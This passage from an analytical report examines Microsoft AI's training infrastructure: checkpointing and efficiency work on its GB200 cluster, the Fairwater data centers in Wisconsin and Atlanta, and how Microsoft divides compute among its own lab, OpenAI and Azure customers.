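| Saving the model takes too long | Training pauses or slows down | Writes the saved copy in the background |
| A chip makes arithmetic errors without reporting them | Repeating a calculation gives a different answer | Stress-tests nodes, and compares repeated steps with the originals |

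Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains everything needed to continue the run: the parameters, the running averages used to update them, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators. MAI stores the parameters and the averages as 32-bit numbers. The method MAI used usually keeps two averages per parameter, in which case a checkpoint of MAI-Base-1 would be about 11.5 terabytes.

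Frequent checkpoints would take a lot of time away from training if it had to stop while the cluster wrote that much data to disk. MAI's software therefore copies the data from the GPUs to the servers' ordinary memory first, and training resumes while a separate process sends the copy to storage in the same data center. The software starts each checkpoint as soon as it can after finishing the last. MAI also rewrote much of the standard checkpointing software, which made saving more than ten times faster.

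After a failure, the run restarts from the last finished checkpoint and repeats the work done since. The 6.5 hours of repeated work could come from 26 failures that each lost 15 minutes of work, or 78 that each lost five. Saving checkpoints more often reduces this loss, but Microsoft AI lists checkpointing among the causes of the slowdowns, so MAI can't save constantly.

MAI keeps standby processes ready within the job so that it can restart quickly without setting up the whole job again. Loading the checkpoint could also delay the restart if thousands of GPUs tried to read the same file at once, so the software reads shared data from storage once and distributes it over the faster links between GPUs.

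### Exact reproducibility

MAI also requires training to be exactly reproducible. Two runs with the same software, settings and arrangement of hardware have to produce models that are identical to the last bit.

This is difficult because computers round decimal numbers, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order they become available, and that order can vary between runs.

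MAI's software fixes the order of these sums, both within each GPU and between GPUs, and the order of the training data. If a repeated step then gives a different result, engineers know that something has changed. For example, the software may be different, or a chip may have started making errors. After a restart, MAI compares the results of the steps it has to repeat with the original results, which also tests the hardware.

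Making training reproducible slows it down. MAI turned off an NVLink feature that speeds up sums across GPUs because it did not guarantee the order of the additions. The reproducible mode of the usual attention software was also so inefficient on GB200s that MAI wrote its own replacement. MAI accepts a lower MFU in return for reproducibility, but gives no figure for the total slowdown.

### Raising MFU from 18% to 22%

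MAI-Base-1 was the fifth version of its design, and version 2 was the first to run on GB200s. It had 23 billion active parameters and used 4,096 GPUs, which at first reached an MFU of 18%. Engineers found that the GPUs were losing the most time to traffic between racks, the reproducible attention software and sending tokens to experts.

Four changes raised MFU to 22%. The biggest speed-up, about 1.1 times, came after MAI let the network hardware read and write GPU memory directly, so more communication could happen during calculation. MAI's replacement attention software made each step 1.06 times faster.

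Another change saved memory. MAI spread the calculated changes to the parameters over many GPUs instead of keeping duplicates. The GPUs then had room to store more of their intermediate results and didn't have to calculate them twice, which made training 1.03 times faster. Engineers also rewrote a small program that prepared tokens for the experts and had been using only 10% of the available memory bandwidth. The new one used about 80%, for another gain of 1.03 times. The four gains multiply:

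1.1 × 1.06 × 1.03 × 1.03 ≈ 1.24

Raising 18% by that factor gives 22.3%, which matches the reported MFU.

Later versions lost some of this improvement. Version 4 had more and smaller experts, so each calculation was shorter and the GPUs spent more time waiting for instructions from the servers' main processors. MFU dropped to 16%, and MAI raised it back to 20% with faster attention software and better batching. The larger version 5 ran short of memory. MAI first spread its parameters more widely, but the GPUs then had to keep fetching them over the network. MAI fixed this by moving intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory, which raised MFU from 18% to 20%.

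Version 4's lower MFU was worth accepting because, by Microsoft AI's measurements, the version 2 design would have needed 1.69 times the training cost to match version 4's quality.

Suleyman called MAI's GB200 cluster operational in November 2025, and Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1 seven months later. Pre-training the base model took only three weeks of that time. A cluster that starts work at the end of 2026 could produce a model in less than seven months, because MAI now has software that works on this type of rack, but MAI would still need time for much more than pre-training.

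### Doubling the cluster

Phoenix is the most likely site of the 16,000-GPU run that trained MAI-Base-2 in August and September 2026, but the evidence is circumstantial. MAI already had a tested GB200 cluster there, and expanding it would probably have been easier than starting again elsewhere. But with 64 GPUs in use per rack, the run would have needed about 250 racks, twice as many as MAI-Base-1, and it is unclear whether Phoenix had that many.

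A cluster twice the size should have about twice as many failures per hour, and each one interrupts the whole run. Downtime and repeated work took up 20.5 of MAI-Base-1's 510 hours, or 4%. If MAI-Base-2's hardware was equally reliable and each recovery took as long, that share would have doubled to about 8%, or roughly three days of a 38-day run.

The total amount of work suggests that MAI avoided this loss or made up for it. If MAI-Base-2 trained on about 50 trillion tokens, its cluster was about as efficient overall as MAI-Base-1's. That is consistent with an MFU of 22% and 90% goodput, but also with an MFU of 25% and 79% goodput. The doubling could therefore have caused many more interruptions, with better software offsetting the lost time.

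MAI achieved the higher utilization of the expert layers by changing how its software managed memory and divided work among the experts, according to Le Monde Informatique. MAI also adopted Muon, a different method for using the model's errors to update its parameters. The earlier method, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, so different GPUs can easily handle different parts of the job. Muon works on whole tables of parameters, so MAI had to adapt it to limit the extra traffic between GPUs.

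Microsoft AI had previously doubled its GPUs from 4,096 to 8,192 with version 4. MFU fell sharply, but Microsoft AI attributes the drop to the smaller experts and does not mention cluster size. Neither doubling seems to have run into a hard limit.

Much larger clusters need a network that can keep working when parts of it fail. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes a system that spreads data over many paths and automatically routes around broken links, so many network failures that would once have interrupted a run no longer do. The design can connect well over 100,000 GPUs with only two layers of switches, and OpenAI and Microsoft already use it in their largest training clusters. Microsoft therefore has experience with networks for much larger runs than MAI has disclosed. However, MAI-Base-1 used InfiniBand, so MAI would probably have to adapt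 and retest its software before it could benefit.

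## The data centers that could hold larger runs

MAI's largest known training run used about 16,000 GPUs. Microsoft has two campuses, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, that together probably have room for about 480,000 GPUs of the same generation. They belong to Fairwater, a family of data centers Microsoft designed for training the largest AI models. MAI would need only a small part of Fairwater to train a much larger model than MAI-Base-2, but Microsoft also built Fairwater for OpenAI.

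The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, both last updated in July 2026, give these figures, apart from the GPU counts, which follow from the power. (IT power is the power available to the computers, without cooling.)

| Part of the site | In use from | H100-equivalents | IT power | GPUs implied |
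|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, Buildings 1 and 2 | October 2025 | 388,000 | 321 MW | 154,000 |
| Wisconsin, Building 1 | April 2026 | 446,000 | 369 MW | 177,000 |
| Atlanta, Buildings 3 and 4 | June 2026 | 381,000 | 315 MW | 151,000 |
| Wisconsin, Building 2 | February 2027 (projected) | 443,000 | 368 MW | 176,000 |
| Wisconsin, Buildings 3 to 11 | May 2028 (projected) | 3.6 million | 1,526 MW | depends on the chip |

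In mid-2026, Atlanta had about 769,000 H100-equivalents and 636 megawatts of power. Wisconsin would reach 889,000 H100-equivalents with its second building and 4.5 million with the rest of its buildings. The table's last row assumes newer chips that do about twice as much computing per watt.

### Counting chips from satellite images

An AI data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and most of the equipment that gets rid of the heat stands outdoors. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its researchers buy satellite images of a site, identify the type of cooling equipment, and count the units and their fans. Manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of similar products then give the likely cooling capacity of each unit:

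IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The researchers compare the result with building permits, filings and company statements, and sometimes with drone footage. They then infer the chip from what the owner was buying at the time. A GPU in a GB200 rack has a rated power of 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, the network and other computers. For the first Wisconsin building:

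369 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 177,000 GPUs

This is the number of chips the building can power, and Microsoft may have installed fewer. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the building could have 264 to 517 megawatts. The method can also produce much larger errors. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook the air-cooled equipment in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, but it rejected that figure as unrealistic for a building of that size.

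Other estimates support the corrected figure. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) estimates that a standard Fairwater has more than 150,000 GPUs and needs about 300 megawatts for them, plus 48 for storage and ordinary processors. State filings cited in Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* (2025) show peak demand near 400 megawatts for the first phase in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's figure becomes 443 megawatts if cooling and other overhead add 20%, as it usually assumes for the largest cloud companies. Judging by the filings, the building may be slightly smaller, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

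Epoch AI estimates the building's cost at $14 billion, far more than the $3.3 billion that Microsoft announced, probably because Microsoft's figure leaves out most of the chips. Epoch AI attributes only about $4.4 billion of its total to land and construction, and the rest to servers and networks.

### What was running in 2026

On June 23, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Fairwater in Wisconsin was "fully operational". The announcement was about the first facility, so it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that only one building was running. Microsoft was still laying foundations and putting up steel for the second facility next door.

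The first facility's start date is less clear. Epoch AI uses April 16, when Microsoft announced on X that the site was live. TheEnergyMag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted at the time that Microsoft had not said whether any workloads were running. Microsoft later said it brought equipment online and carried out startup work in April, so the full building may not have been available until closer to June.

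Microsoft also called the site the most powerful supercomputer in the world, although Epoch AI credits Atlanta with more computing power. The claim makes sense if each Fairwater counts as a separate machine, since Atlanta has two smaller ones. Atlanta's second Fairwater is also less certain, because Epoch AI saw equipment still lying around Building 4 in mid-May and lists no later high-resolution image to confirm the June start.

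The projection for Wisconsin's second building is harder to accept. Epoch AI based the February 2027 date partly on a Microsoft statement from March 2025, and kept it in July 2026, a month after Microsoft had given 2028 as the completion date. Some evidence supports the early date. The building's main shell looked almost complete in May, and Building 4 in Atlanta had a nearly finished roof eight months before Epoch AI's estimated start date. But Microsoft knows its own schedule, and in October *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) still gave 2028. Microsoft might use part of the building before then, but that is too uncertain for outsiders to count on.

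May 2028 now also looks too early for the rest of the Wisconsin campus to be finished. Epoch AI assumed that Microsoft would build nine more buildings in two years, starting in May 2026. Casey reports that in October Microsoft changed the plan to seven buildings, increased the floor space from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet, and said the new layout would bring the capacity into use sooner. Village planners approved the change on October 14. Microsoft still said "vertical construction" had yet to start, so a two-year build would end in late 2028 at the earliest.

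The two campuses will probably have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents between them for most of 2027. The newer chips that MAI is known to have used amount to about 52,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of that.

### Inside a Fairwater

Each Fairwater has a two-story hall for the GPUs and a separate building for storage and ordinary processors, which prepare the training data. The first one in Wisconsin stands on 315 acres and has 1.2 million square feet of floor space.

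The hall uses the same 72-GPU racks as MAI's cluster in Phoenix. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) puts their power at about 140 kilowatts per rack and 1,360 kilowatts per row. Air can't carry away that much heat from such a small space, so liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and then to large coolers outside. In Wisconsin, 172 fans, each 20 feet across, blow air over the coolers. The liquid circulates in a closed loop and doesn't evaporate. Microsoft says the first fill at Atlanta takes as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and expects it to last at least six years.

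Packing the racks closely and stacking them on two floors keeps the cables between them short. This reduces delay and lets more GPUs fit within the range of the fastest network equipment.

Microsoft calls the network inside each Fairwater "flat", meaning that data passes through only two layers of switches on its way between racks. Lockwood, who writes technical notes on supercomputers, has worked out how two layers could be enough. A switch with 64 ports can connect 32 GPUs below it and use the other 32 ports to reach the upper layer. Each switch in the upper layer can reach 64 lower ones, so the whole network joins 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs at full speed. But if Microsoft splits each 800-gigabit port into eight 100-gigabit ports, every switch has 512:

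512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs

Each GPU then sends its data over eight parallel networks. Epoch AI's estimates imply somewhat more GPUs than this in each Fairwater. Microsoft may be using larger switches or letting GPUs share some links at busy times, or the estimates may be a little high. In any case, one Fairwater can put roughly ten times as many GPUs on a single network as MAI used for MAI-Base-2. The network runs on Ethernet rather than InfiniBand.

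A building this size also puts unusual demands on the electrical grid. During training, all the GPUs calculate at once and then wait for data at once, so the building's power draw can swing sharply. Microsoft gives the GPUs filler work while they wait, has them limit their own power, and uses on-site energy storage to smooth out the remaining swings.

In Atlanta, Microsoft left out backup generators and batteries for the GPUs because it expects the grid there to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year. Omitting them makes sense for training because a run can restart from its last checkpoint.

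### What the link between the sites allows

Microsoft has connected its data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with its own fiber-optic network, which it calls the AI WAN (wide area network). Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training now needs more infrastructure than one or two data centers can provide. Microsoft chose sites far apart because no single place had enough land and power.

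The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Light in a fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a signal between them takes at least 5.6 milliseconds. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta on 100,000 GPUs in several nearby buildings. There, 99% of messages within a building arrive in 40 microseconds or less. A signal between Wisconsin and Atlanta takes at least 140 times that long.

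How much this matters depends on how often the sites have to exchange data. MAI couldn't put half of a model's experts in each state, for example. Two round trips at each of MAI-Base-1's 39 expert layers would make 156 crossings per training step, adding almost 0.9 seconds to a step that took 7.4 seconds, even on a link with unlimited capacity.

It would work much better for each site to hold a full copy of the model, as each rack in Phoenix does, and for the sites to combine their changes to the parameters only once per step. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 16 bits per change, each step would send about 45 terabits in each direction. According to Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, the AI WAN carries up to 400 terabits per second (Lockwood, *Multicluster training*). At that speed the exchange would take about 0.11 seconds, plus 0.01 for the round trip.

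A 0.12-second exchange hardly matters when 16,000 GPUs take about eight seconds per step, but more GPUs would finish each step sooner. If 300,000 GPUs, half at each site, trained MAI-Base-2 with the 134 million tokens per step that MAI used for MAI-Base-1, a step would take only about 0.4 seconds. The exchange could add more than a quarter to the training time, unless the software overlapped some of it with other calculations. Using four times as many tokens per step would cut the extra time to about 7%. However, beyond a certain step size, the model learns less from each token.

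MAI could also keep the model's early layers at one site and its later layers at the other. The link would then carry each token's intermediate results instead of the changes to the parameters. Li and colleagues found that this suits mixture-of-experts models when the link is slow, because the changes to the parameters grow with the total number of experts, while each token's intermediate results do not. In a test with 128 experts and a link 16 times slower than the GPUs behind it, dividing the layers made training 49% faster than dividing the data. The AI WAN is a much tighter bottleneck, since the GPUs in one Atlanta Fairwater can send data about 300 times as fast as Guthrie's 400 terabits per second.

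Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that training across distant sites is technically feasible, and notes that Nvidia has tested it between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and complicate the software. Li and colleagues found more than 20 times as much data loss between regions as within a building. Microsoft has not named a model it trained across both Fairwater sites.

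Reinforcement learning would be easier to run over the link. GPUs in Atlanta could generate answers while GPUs in Wisconsin update the model, and the sites would need to exchange only text and an occasional new copy of the parameters. MAI already divides this work between separate groups of chips.

### Who uses the sites

Microsoft says the network connecting its Fairwater sites will support OpenAI, the MAI Superintelligence Team and Copilot, among others. This is the best evidence that MAI will get some of the capacity, but Microsoft was describing the whole network and did not promise MAI a specific building or number of chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users of each site but does not estimate how much of the capacity each will use.

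Ontiveros and colleagues went further in November 2025, calling the Wisconsin facility "fully dedicated to OpenAI" and describing Atlanta as OpenAI's too. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Guthrie shows Atlanta to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and says it would offer ten times the training capacity used for OpenAI's GPT-5. Nadella says in the same interview that Microsoft would also use the site to generate data and run finished models, and that it would not serve only one workload forever.

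Both accounts could be right if OpenAI was the first tenant and Microsoft kept the option of moving other work in. Something similar may have happened in Arizona. Among the clusters Microsoft built for OpenAI, Ontiveros and colleagues list a site there with about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings, two of which got GB200s in 2025. MAI trained MAI-Base-1 on GB200s in Phoenix in 2026. If it used the same buildings, MAI took over part of an OpenAI site, but it may have had a separate building nearby.

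No public source gives MAI's share of Fairwater, and MAI has not disclosed a training run at either site. The share could be zero, or large enough to train a frontier model.

### What one building could train

The first Wisconsin building shows how much depends on that share. At the 18% of rated speed that MAI's last two base models averaged, the entire building could do this much in 90 days:

446,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.18 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

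| Share of the building | GPUs | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 177,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 26 times |
| A quarter | 44,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6 times |
| A tenth | 18,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 times |

The calculation uses the 16-bit speed, as MAI does. Epoch AI also publishes the building's 8-bit speed, which would double the answer by mistake.

The bottom row is the most reliable because a tenth of the building is only slightly bigger than the cluster that trained MAI-Base-2, and most of the increase in compute comes from running for 90 days instead of 38. The top row is optimistic. Its total would fall to about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if MAI again kept eight GPUs in every rack as spares.

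To use the whole building, MAI would also have to split each passage, or the model itself, among several GPUs, and the extra communication could push efficiency below 18%. Giving each GPU its own passage, as MAI did for MAI-Base-1, would mean 2.6 billion tokens per step on 157,000 GPUs. Epoch AI, extrapolating from published research, estimates a useful limit of about 1.1 billion tokens per step for a model trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, and the limit is proportional to the square root of the amount of data. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with MAI-Base-2's ratio of data to parameters would use about 250 trillion tokens, so its limit would be only about 400 million per step.

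Better software could raise it instead. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the first half of the Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common outside estimate, the chips would have to average nearly half of their 16-bit rated speed. That assumption is reasonable for comparing data centers, but MAI has not come close to that speed.

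### Chips in other companies' data centers

Microsoft also rents AI chips from "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting them out. Parameter, a financial news site, reports that Microsoft committed more than $33 billion to four of them: Nebius, CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda. The Nebius contract, announced in September 2025, is worth $19.4 billion and covers more than 100,000 GB300 chips. According to Parameter, Microsoft planned to use rented chips for internal projects and keep its own data centers for customers.

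A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could let MAI train on a system six times as large as the one it used for MAI-Base-2, without Microsoft having to take chips from OpenAI. There is a precedent, since Parameter reports that MAI trained its first models under Suleyman at a CoreWeave site in Oregon.

The evidence that the Nebius chips went to MAI is weak, however. "Internal projects" could include Copilot and other products. Ontiveros and colleagues, writing two months after the deal, said that Microsoft was renting from neoclouds to resell the capacity to customers, which is nearly the opposite of Parameter's account. The GB300s that MAI used for MAI-Thinking-1 were in Microsoft's own data centers. MAI may use the Nebius chips for experiments or for a model it has not announced, but none of its published training runs has involved them. It is also unclear whether Nebius is installing them all in one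 place, as a single large run would require.

Nadella said in the Patel interview that Microsoft was still taking as much outside computing capacity as it could get, including some from Oracle. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the analysis by Ontiveros and colleagues, estimated in 2026 that Microsoft had contracted for more than 10 gigawatts of new capacity through leases, neoclouds, power agreements and its own construction. Most of that capacity is for the whole company, not just for training its own models, and a working cluster may come years after a contract is signed.

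### What holds up new sites

Some of the delay was Microsoft's choice. In the second half of 2024 it stopped signing most new leases and slowed its own construction, and in January 2025 it paused the second phase in Wisconsin. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the pause affected more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that would have been ready by 2028. They blame "a lack of belief in AI". Nadella says he did not want to build for a single customer, or to fill too many buildings with one generation of chips, because later racks would need very different power and cooling.

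Nadella's point about the chips is fair, but the pause was badly timed for MAI. Microsoft cleared the land for the first Wisconsin building in July 2023, Epoch AI estimates, and had it running less than three years later. Without the pause, the second building might have been ready for a training run in 2027.

Grid connections are another limit. Utilities take more than 55 months on average to process requests for connections above 200 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, and one Fairwater needs well over 300 megawatts. Microsoft has paid in advance for grid upgrades in Wisconsin and expects new gas-fired generation near the campus. Ontiveros and colleagues did not expect the transmission lines to be ready for the full expansion before mid-2027. If Microsoft finishes the second facility in 2028, construction will probably have delayed it more than the power lines.

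Labor is scarce too. Nearly 10,000 construction workers helped build the first Wisconsin facility, and Microsoft needs many of the same trades for the second facility, the buildings to the north and a planned site in Kenosha, about eight miles away.

On July 1, 2026, neighbors filed a class-action lawsuit over noise, light, dust and truck traffic (Lee, 2026, *Microsoft AI data center faces Wisconsin lawsuit over noise and light pollution*). When planners approved the new layout in October, they attached more than a dozen conditions, one of which requires Microsoft to look into noise protection for part of the site.

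## Dividing Microsoft's capacity between its own lab, OpenAI and customers

Microsoft has far more AI chips than MAI would need for a frontier training run, but OpenAI, Anthropic, ordinary Azure customers and Microsoft's own products all compete for them. Microsoft does not publish how many chips each group gets, so outsiders have to estimate the split from signed contracts, capital spending and what executives tell investors.

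### Capacity Microsoft has already sold

Microsoft had a commercial backlog of $677 billion at the end of September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. The backlog is money that customers have contracted to pay but Microsoft has not yet earned as revenue. It includes Office subscriptions and other software, so only part of it will require AI chips.

OpenAI accounts for the largest known share. On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said OpenAI made up about 45% of the company's $625 billion backlog, or roughly $281 billion. On the July 2026 call she gave only growth rates, but they imply a minimum for OpenAI. The total backlog had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, so it was about $368 billion a year earlier. Without OpenAI it had grown 25%, so other customers could account for at most $460 billion of the new total, leaving at least about $215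 billion for OpenAI.

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, an average of nearly $7 billion a year, whether or not it uses the capacity. Herrera (2026) reported the figure from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

Microsoft's contract with Nebius works out to about $194,000 per GB300 over the life of the contract, which gives a rough idea of how many chips this money could rent. At that price, Anthropic's commitment would cover about 230,000 chips, and the $250 billion that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to add to its Azure spending would cover about 1.3 million. The real numbers are probably lower, since Azure presumably charges more than Nebius charges Microsoft, and some of the money pays for storage and ordinary processors. By comparison,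 MAI's known fleet of newer chips is about 21,000.

Microsoft has yet to deliver most of OpenAI's contracted capacity. Its cloud business took in $214 billion in the year to June 2026, and Hood said nearly 90% of it came from customers other than frontier model companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and their peers therefore paid somewhat more than $21 billion together. At that rate, OpenAI would take about ten years to use up its backlog. The average contract in the backlog, weighted by value, lasts only 2.3 years, so Microsoft is presumably planning to give OpenAI much more capacity in 2027 and 2028, when MAI also wants to grow.

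The computing capacity that Copilot and the other Azure customers use is harder to measure, because the figures below cover seats, users and revenue, not chips. Microsoft had more than 30 million paid seats for the Office version of Copilot in July 2026, and 50 million people used GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. In October, Microsoft disclosed Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time, reporting $33.2 billion for the three months to September, 48% more than a year before (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*).

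### The contract with OpenAI

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI prevented MAI from building a frontier model, however many chips it had. The contract barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, without OpenAI. It also set a limit, in FLOP, on the models Microsoft could train for itself, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026), which does not give the figure. MAI trained MAI-1-preview under the old terms, so the limit was presumably above that model, but the model's size is unknown.

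The two companies have since changed the contract twice:

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's right to pursue AGI | Only with OpenAI | Alone or with others | No announced change |
| Limit on Microsoft's training runs | A ceiling in FLOP | Applies only to AGI work that uses OpenAI's technology | No announced change |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, ending before 2032 | Exclusive until AGI, extended through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
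| OpenAI's choice of computing supplier | Microsoft had first refusal | OpenAI can buy from anyone | No announced change |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Mainly Azure | Azure for API products, any cloud for others | Any cloud, but Azure first |

The main change announced in October 2025 was that "Microsoft can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties" (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* called this a major shift from the earlier ban.

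If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declares AGI, the models are still subject to compute thresholds "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". The companies did not publish the thresholds. That comparison was to systems in October 2025, so the thresholds could be less generous by 2027 standards.

MAI can probably avoid the contract's thresholds. Suleyman says it trains its reasoning models from scratch and does not distill from other labs, meaning that it does not train on their models' output. But the contract's definition of intellectual property also includes the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, so the thresholds might apply if MAI used a training technique it learned from OpenAI.

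Under the same agreement, OpenAI "contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services", and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. A later joint statement from the two companies confirmed that OpenAI could commit to more computing elsewhere, including through Stargate, its own program of giant data centers. Microsoft therefore had a very large order to fill, but OpenAI no longer had to offer it any further orders before going to a competitor.

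On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced another amendment in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft's license is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI can serve all its products to customers on any cloud provider. Azure still gets new OpenAI products first, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI.

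Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft now has more reason to own a frontier model, because competitors can sell OpenAI's. But it also keeps more of the money when it uses a chip to run an OpenAI model for a customer, so each chip it gives MAI instead costs it more in lost profit.

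### Where the capital spending goes

Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion on capital projects in calendar 2026, according to Herrera. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September and forecast more than $50 billion for the next quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the first Fairwater building in Wisconsin cost $14 billion, including its chips. At that price, the 2026 budget would pay for about twelve such buildings.

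The spending is split between short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors, and long-lived assets, such as data center sites, which can earn money for 15 years or more. About half went to short-lived assets in the quarter to September 2025, CIO Dive reports. Their share was two-thirds in the following quarter and about three-quarters in the quarter reported in October 2026, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese report on the October 2026 earnings call. In that latest quarter, roughly $34 billion went to short-lived assets and $11 billion to long-lived ones.

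This shift suggests that Microsoft is filling buildings it already has, which is good for anyone waiting for chips. But part of the increase in spending covers higher memory and storage prices, so the number of chips has grown more slowly than the spending.

An accounting change also makes the annual total look smaller. In July 2026, Microsoft began assuming that its data centers would last 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases, which are not part of capital spending. Hood therefore adjusted the forecast for 2026 to about $175 billion and said the underlying plans had not changed.

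In the latest quarter, however, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion after forecasting more than $50 billion, partly because other companies delivered capacity late. 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that some of that capacity slipped to "the second half", which must mean the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year, from January to June 2027. Suleyman had expected MAI to get its large-scale computing power before the end of 2026. It is not known whether any of the late capacity was meant for MAI.

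### Who gets the new chips

In January 2026, Hood gave the clearest account of how Microsoft divides its GPUs, when an analyst asked why Azure was not growing faster given how much the company was spending. She said Microsoft first covers the growing use of its own Copilot products, then invests in research and product development, including GPUs for the AI researchers it has been hiring, and gives Azure customers the remainder. She suggested that investors treat her Azure forecasts as a guide to how much capacity Microsoft has allocated to Azure.

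By that account, MAI has priority over Azure's customers. But "research and development" covers more than MAI, and Hood did not say how much of it goes to training large models. She was also speaking about new chips. Microsoft presumably cannot reassign chips each quarter if it has already promised them to OpenAI under a contract.

She said that if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online between July and December 2025, Azure's growth in the latest quarter would have been "over 40" percent, compared with the 39% Microsoft reported. Because "over 40" is only a minimum, the policy may have slowed Azure's growth by little more than one percentage point or by a good deal more.

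Satya Nadella defended the choice on the same call, telling investors that he did not want to maximize only one of Microsoft's businesses and that "compute is also R&D". He had made a similar argument in October 2025, when Hood admitted that "we have been short in Azure" and that revenue could have been higher. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, Nadella said then that "we have to fund our own R&D and model capability" and that he felt better each time Microsoft turned some business down.

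The latest figures allow a rough estimate of how much cloud growth Microsoft gives up to train MAI's models. Azure's quarterly revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, from about $22.4 billion a year earlier, so each percentage point of growth was worth about $224 million. The computation for MAI-Base-2, which took place mostly in that quarter, would have cost about $60 million at the rate used earlier, equivalent to about a quarter of a percentage point of growth.

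A much larger cluster would have a more visible effect on Azure's growth. If MAI had kept 100,000 GPUs for itself all quarter, Microsoft would have forgone about $900 million in revenue at the same rate, and Azure would have grown 44% instead of 48%. Microsoft could afford that, but the price would be high because its investors watch Azure's growth more closely than any other number.

Microsoft's operating expenses also include MAI's computing, because the company counts research computing as an operating expense. In July, Hood forecast operating expenses of about $16.85 billion for the quarter to September, up 7% to 8%, or about $1.2 billion, from a year before, and attributed the rise to research computing and talent. Epoch AI's figures for Wisconsin imply that servers and networks cost about $54,000 per GPU. Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over six years, so 100,000 GPUs would add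 about $225 million a quarter, plus power and buildings. The forecast rise could therefore have covered a large increase in MAI's computing power, but the same money could also have gone on salaries or other research teams.

In October 2026, Hood said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Engineers had found ways to get more out of the existing GPUs, processors and storage, and Microsoft gave the freed capacity to Foundry, the platform on which Azure customers use AI models. Similar savings in the quarters ending in December and June also went to Azure, where Hood said the extra capacity "was quickly monetized". Microsoft may put research ahead of Azure when it plans how to use new chips, but it seems to sell capacity that becomes available unexpectedly during a quarter.

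### Maia 200

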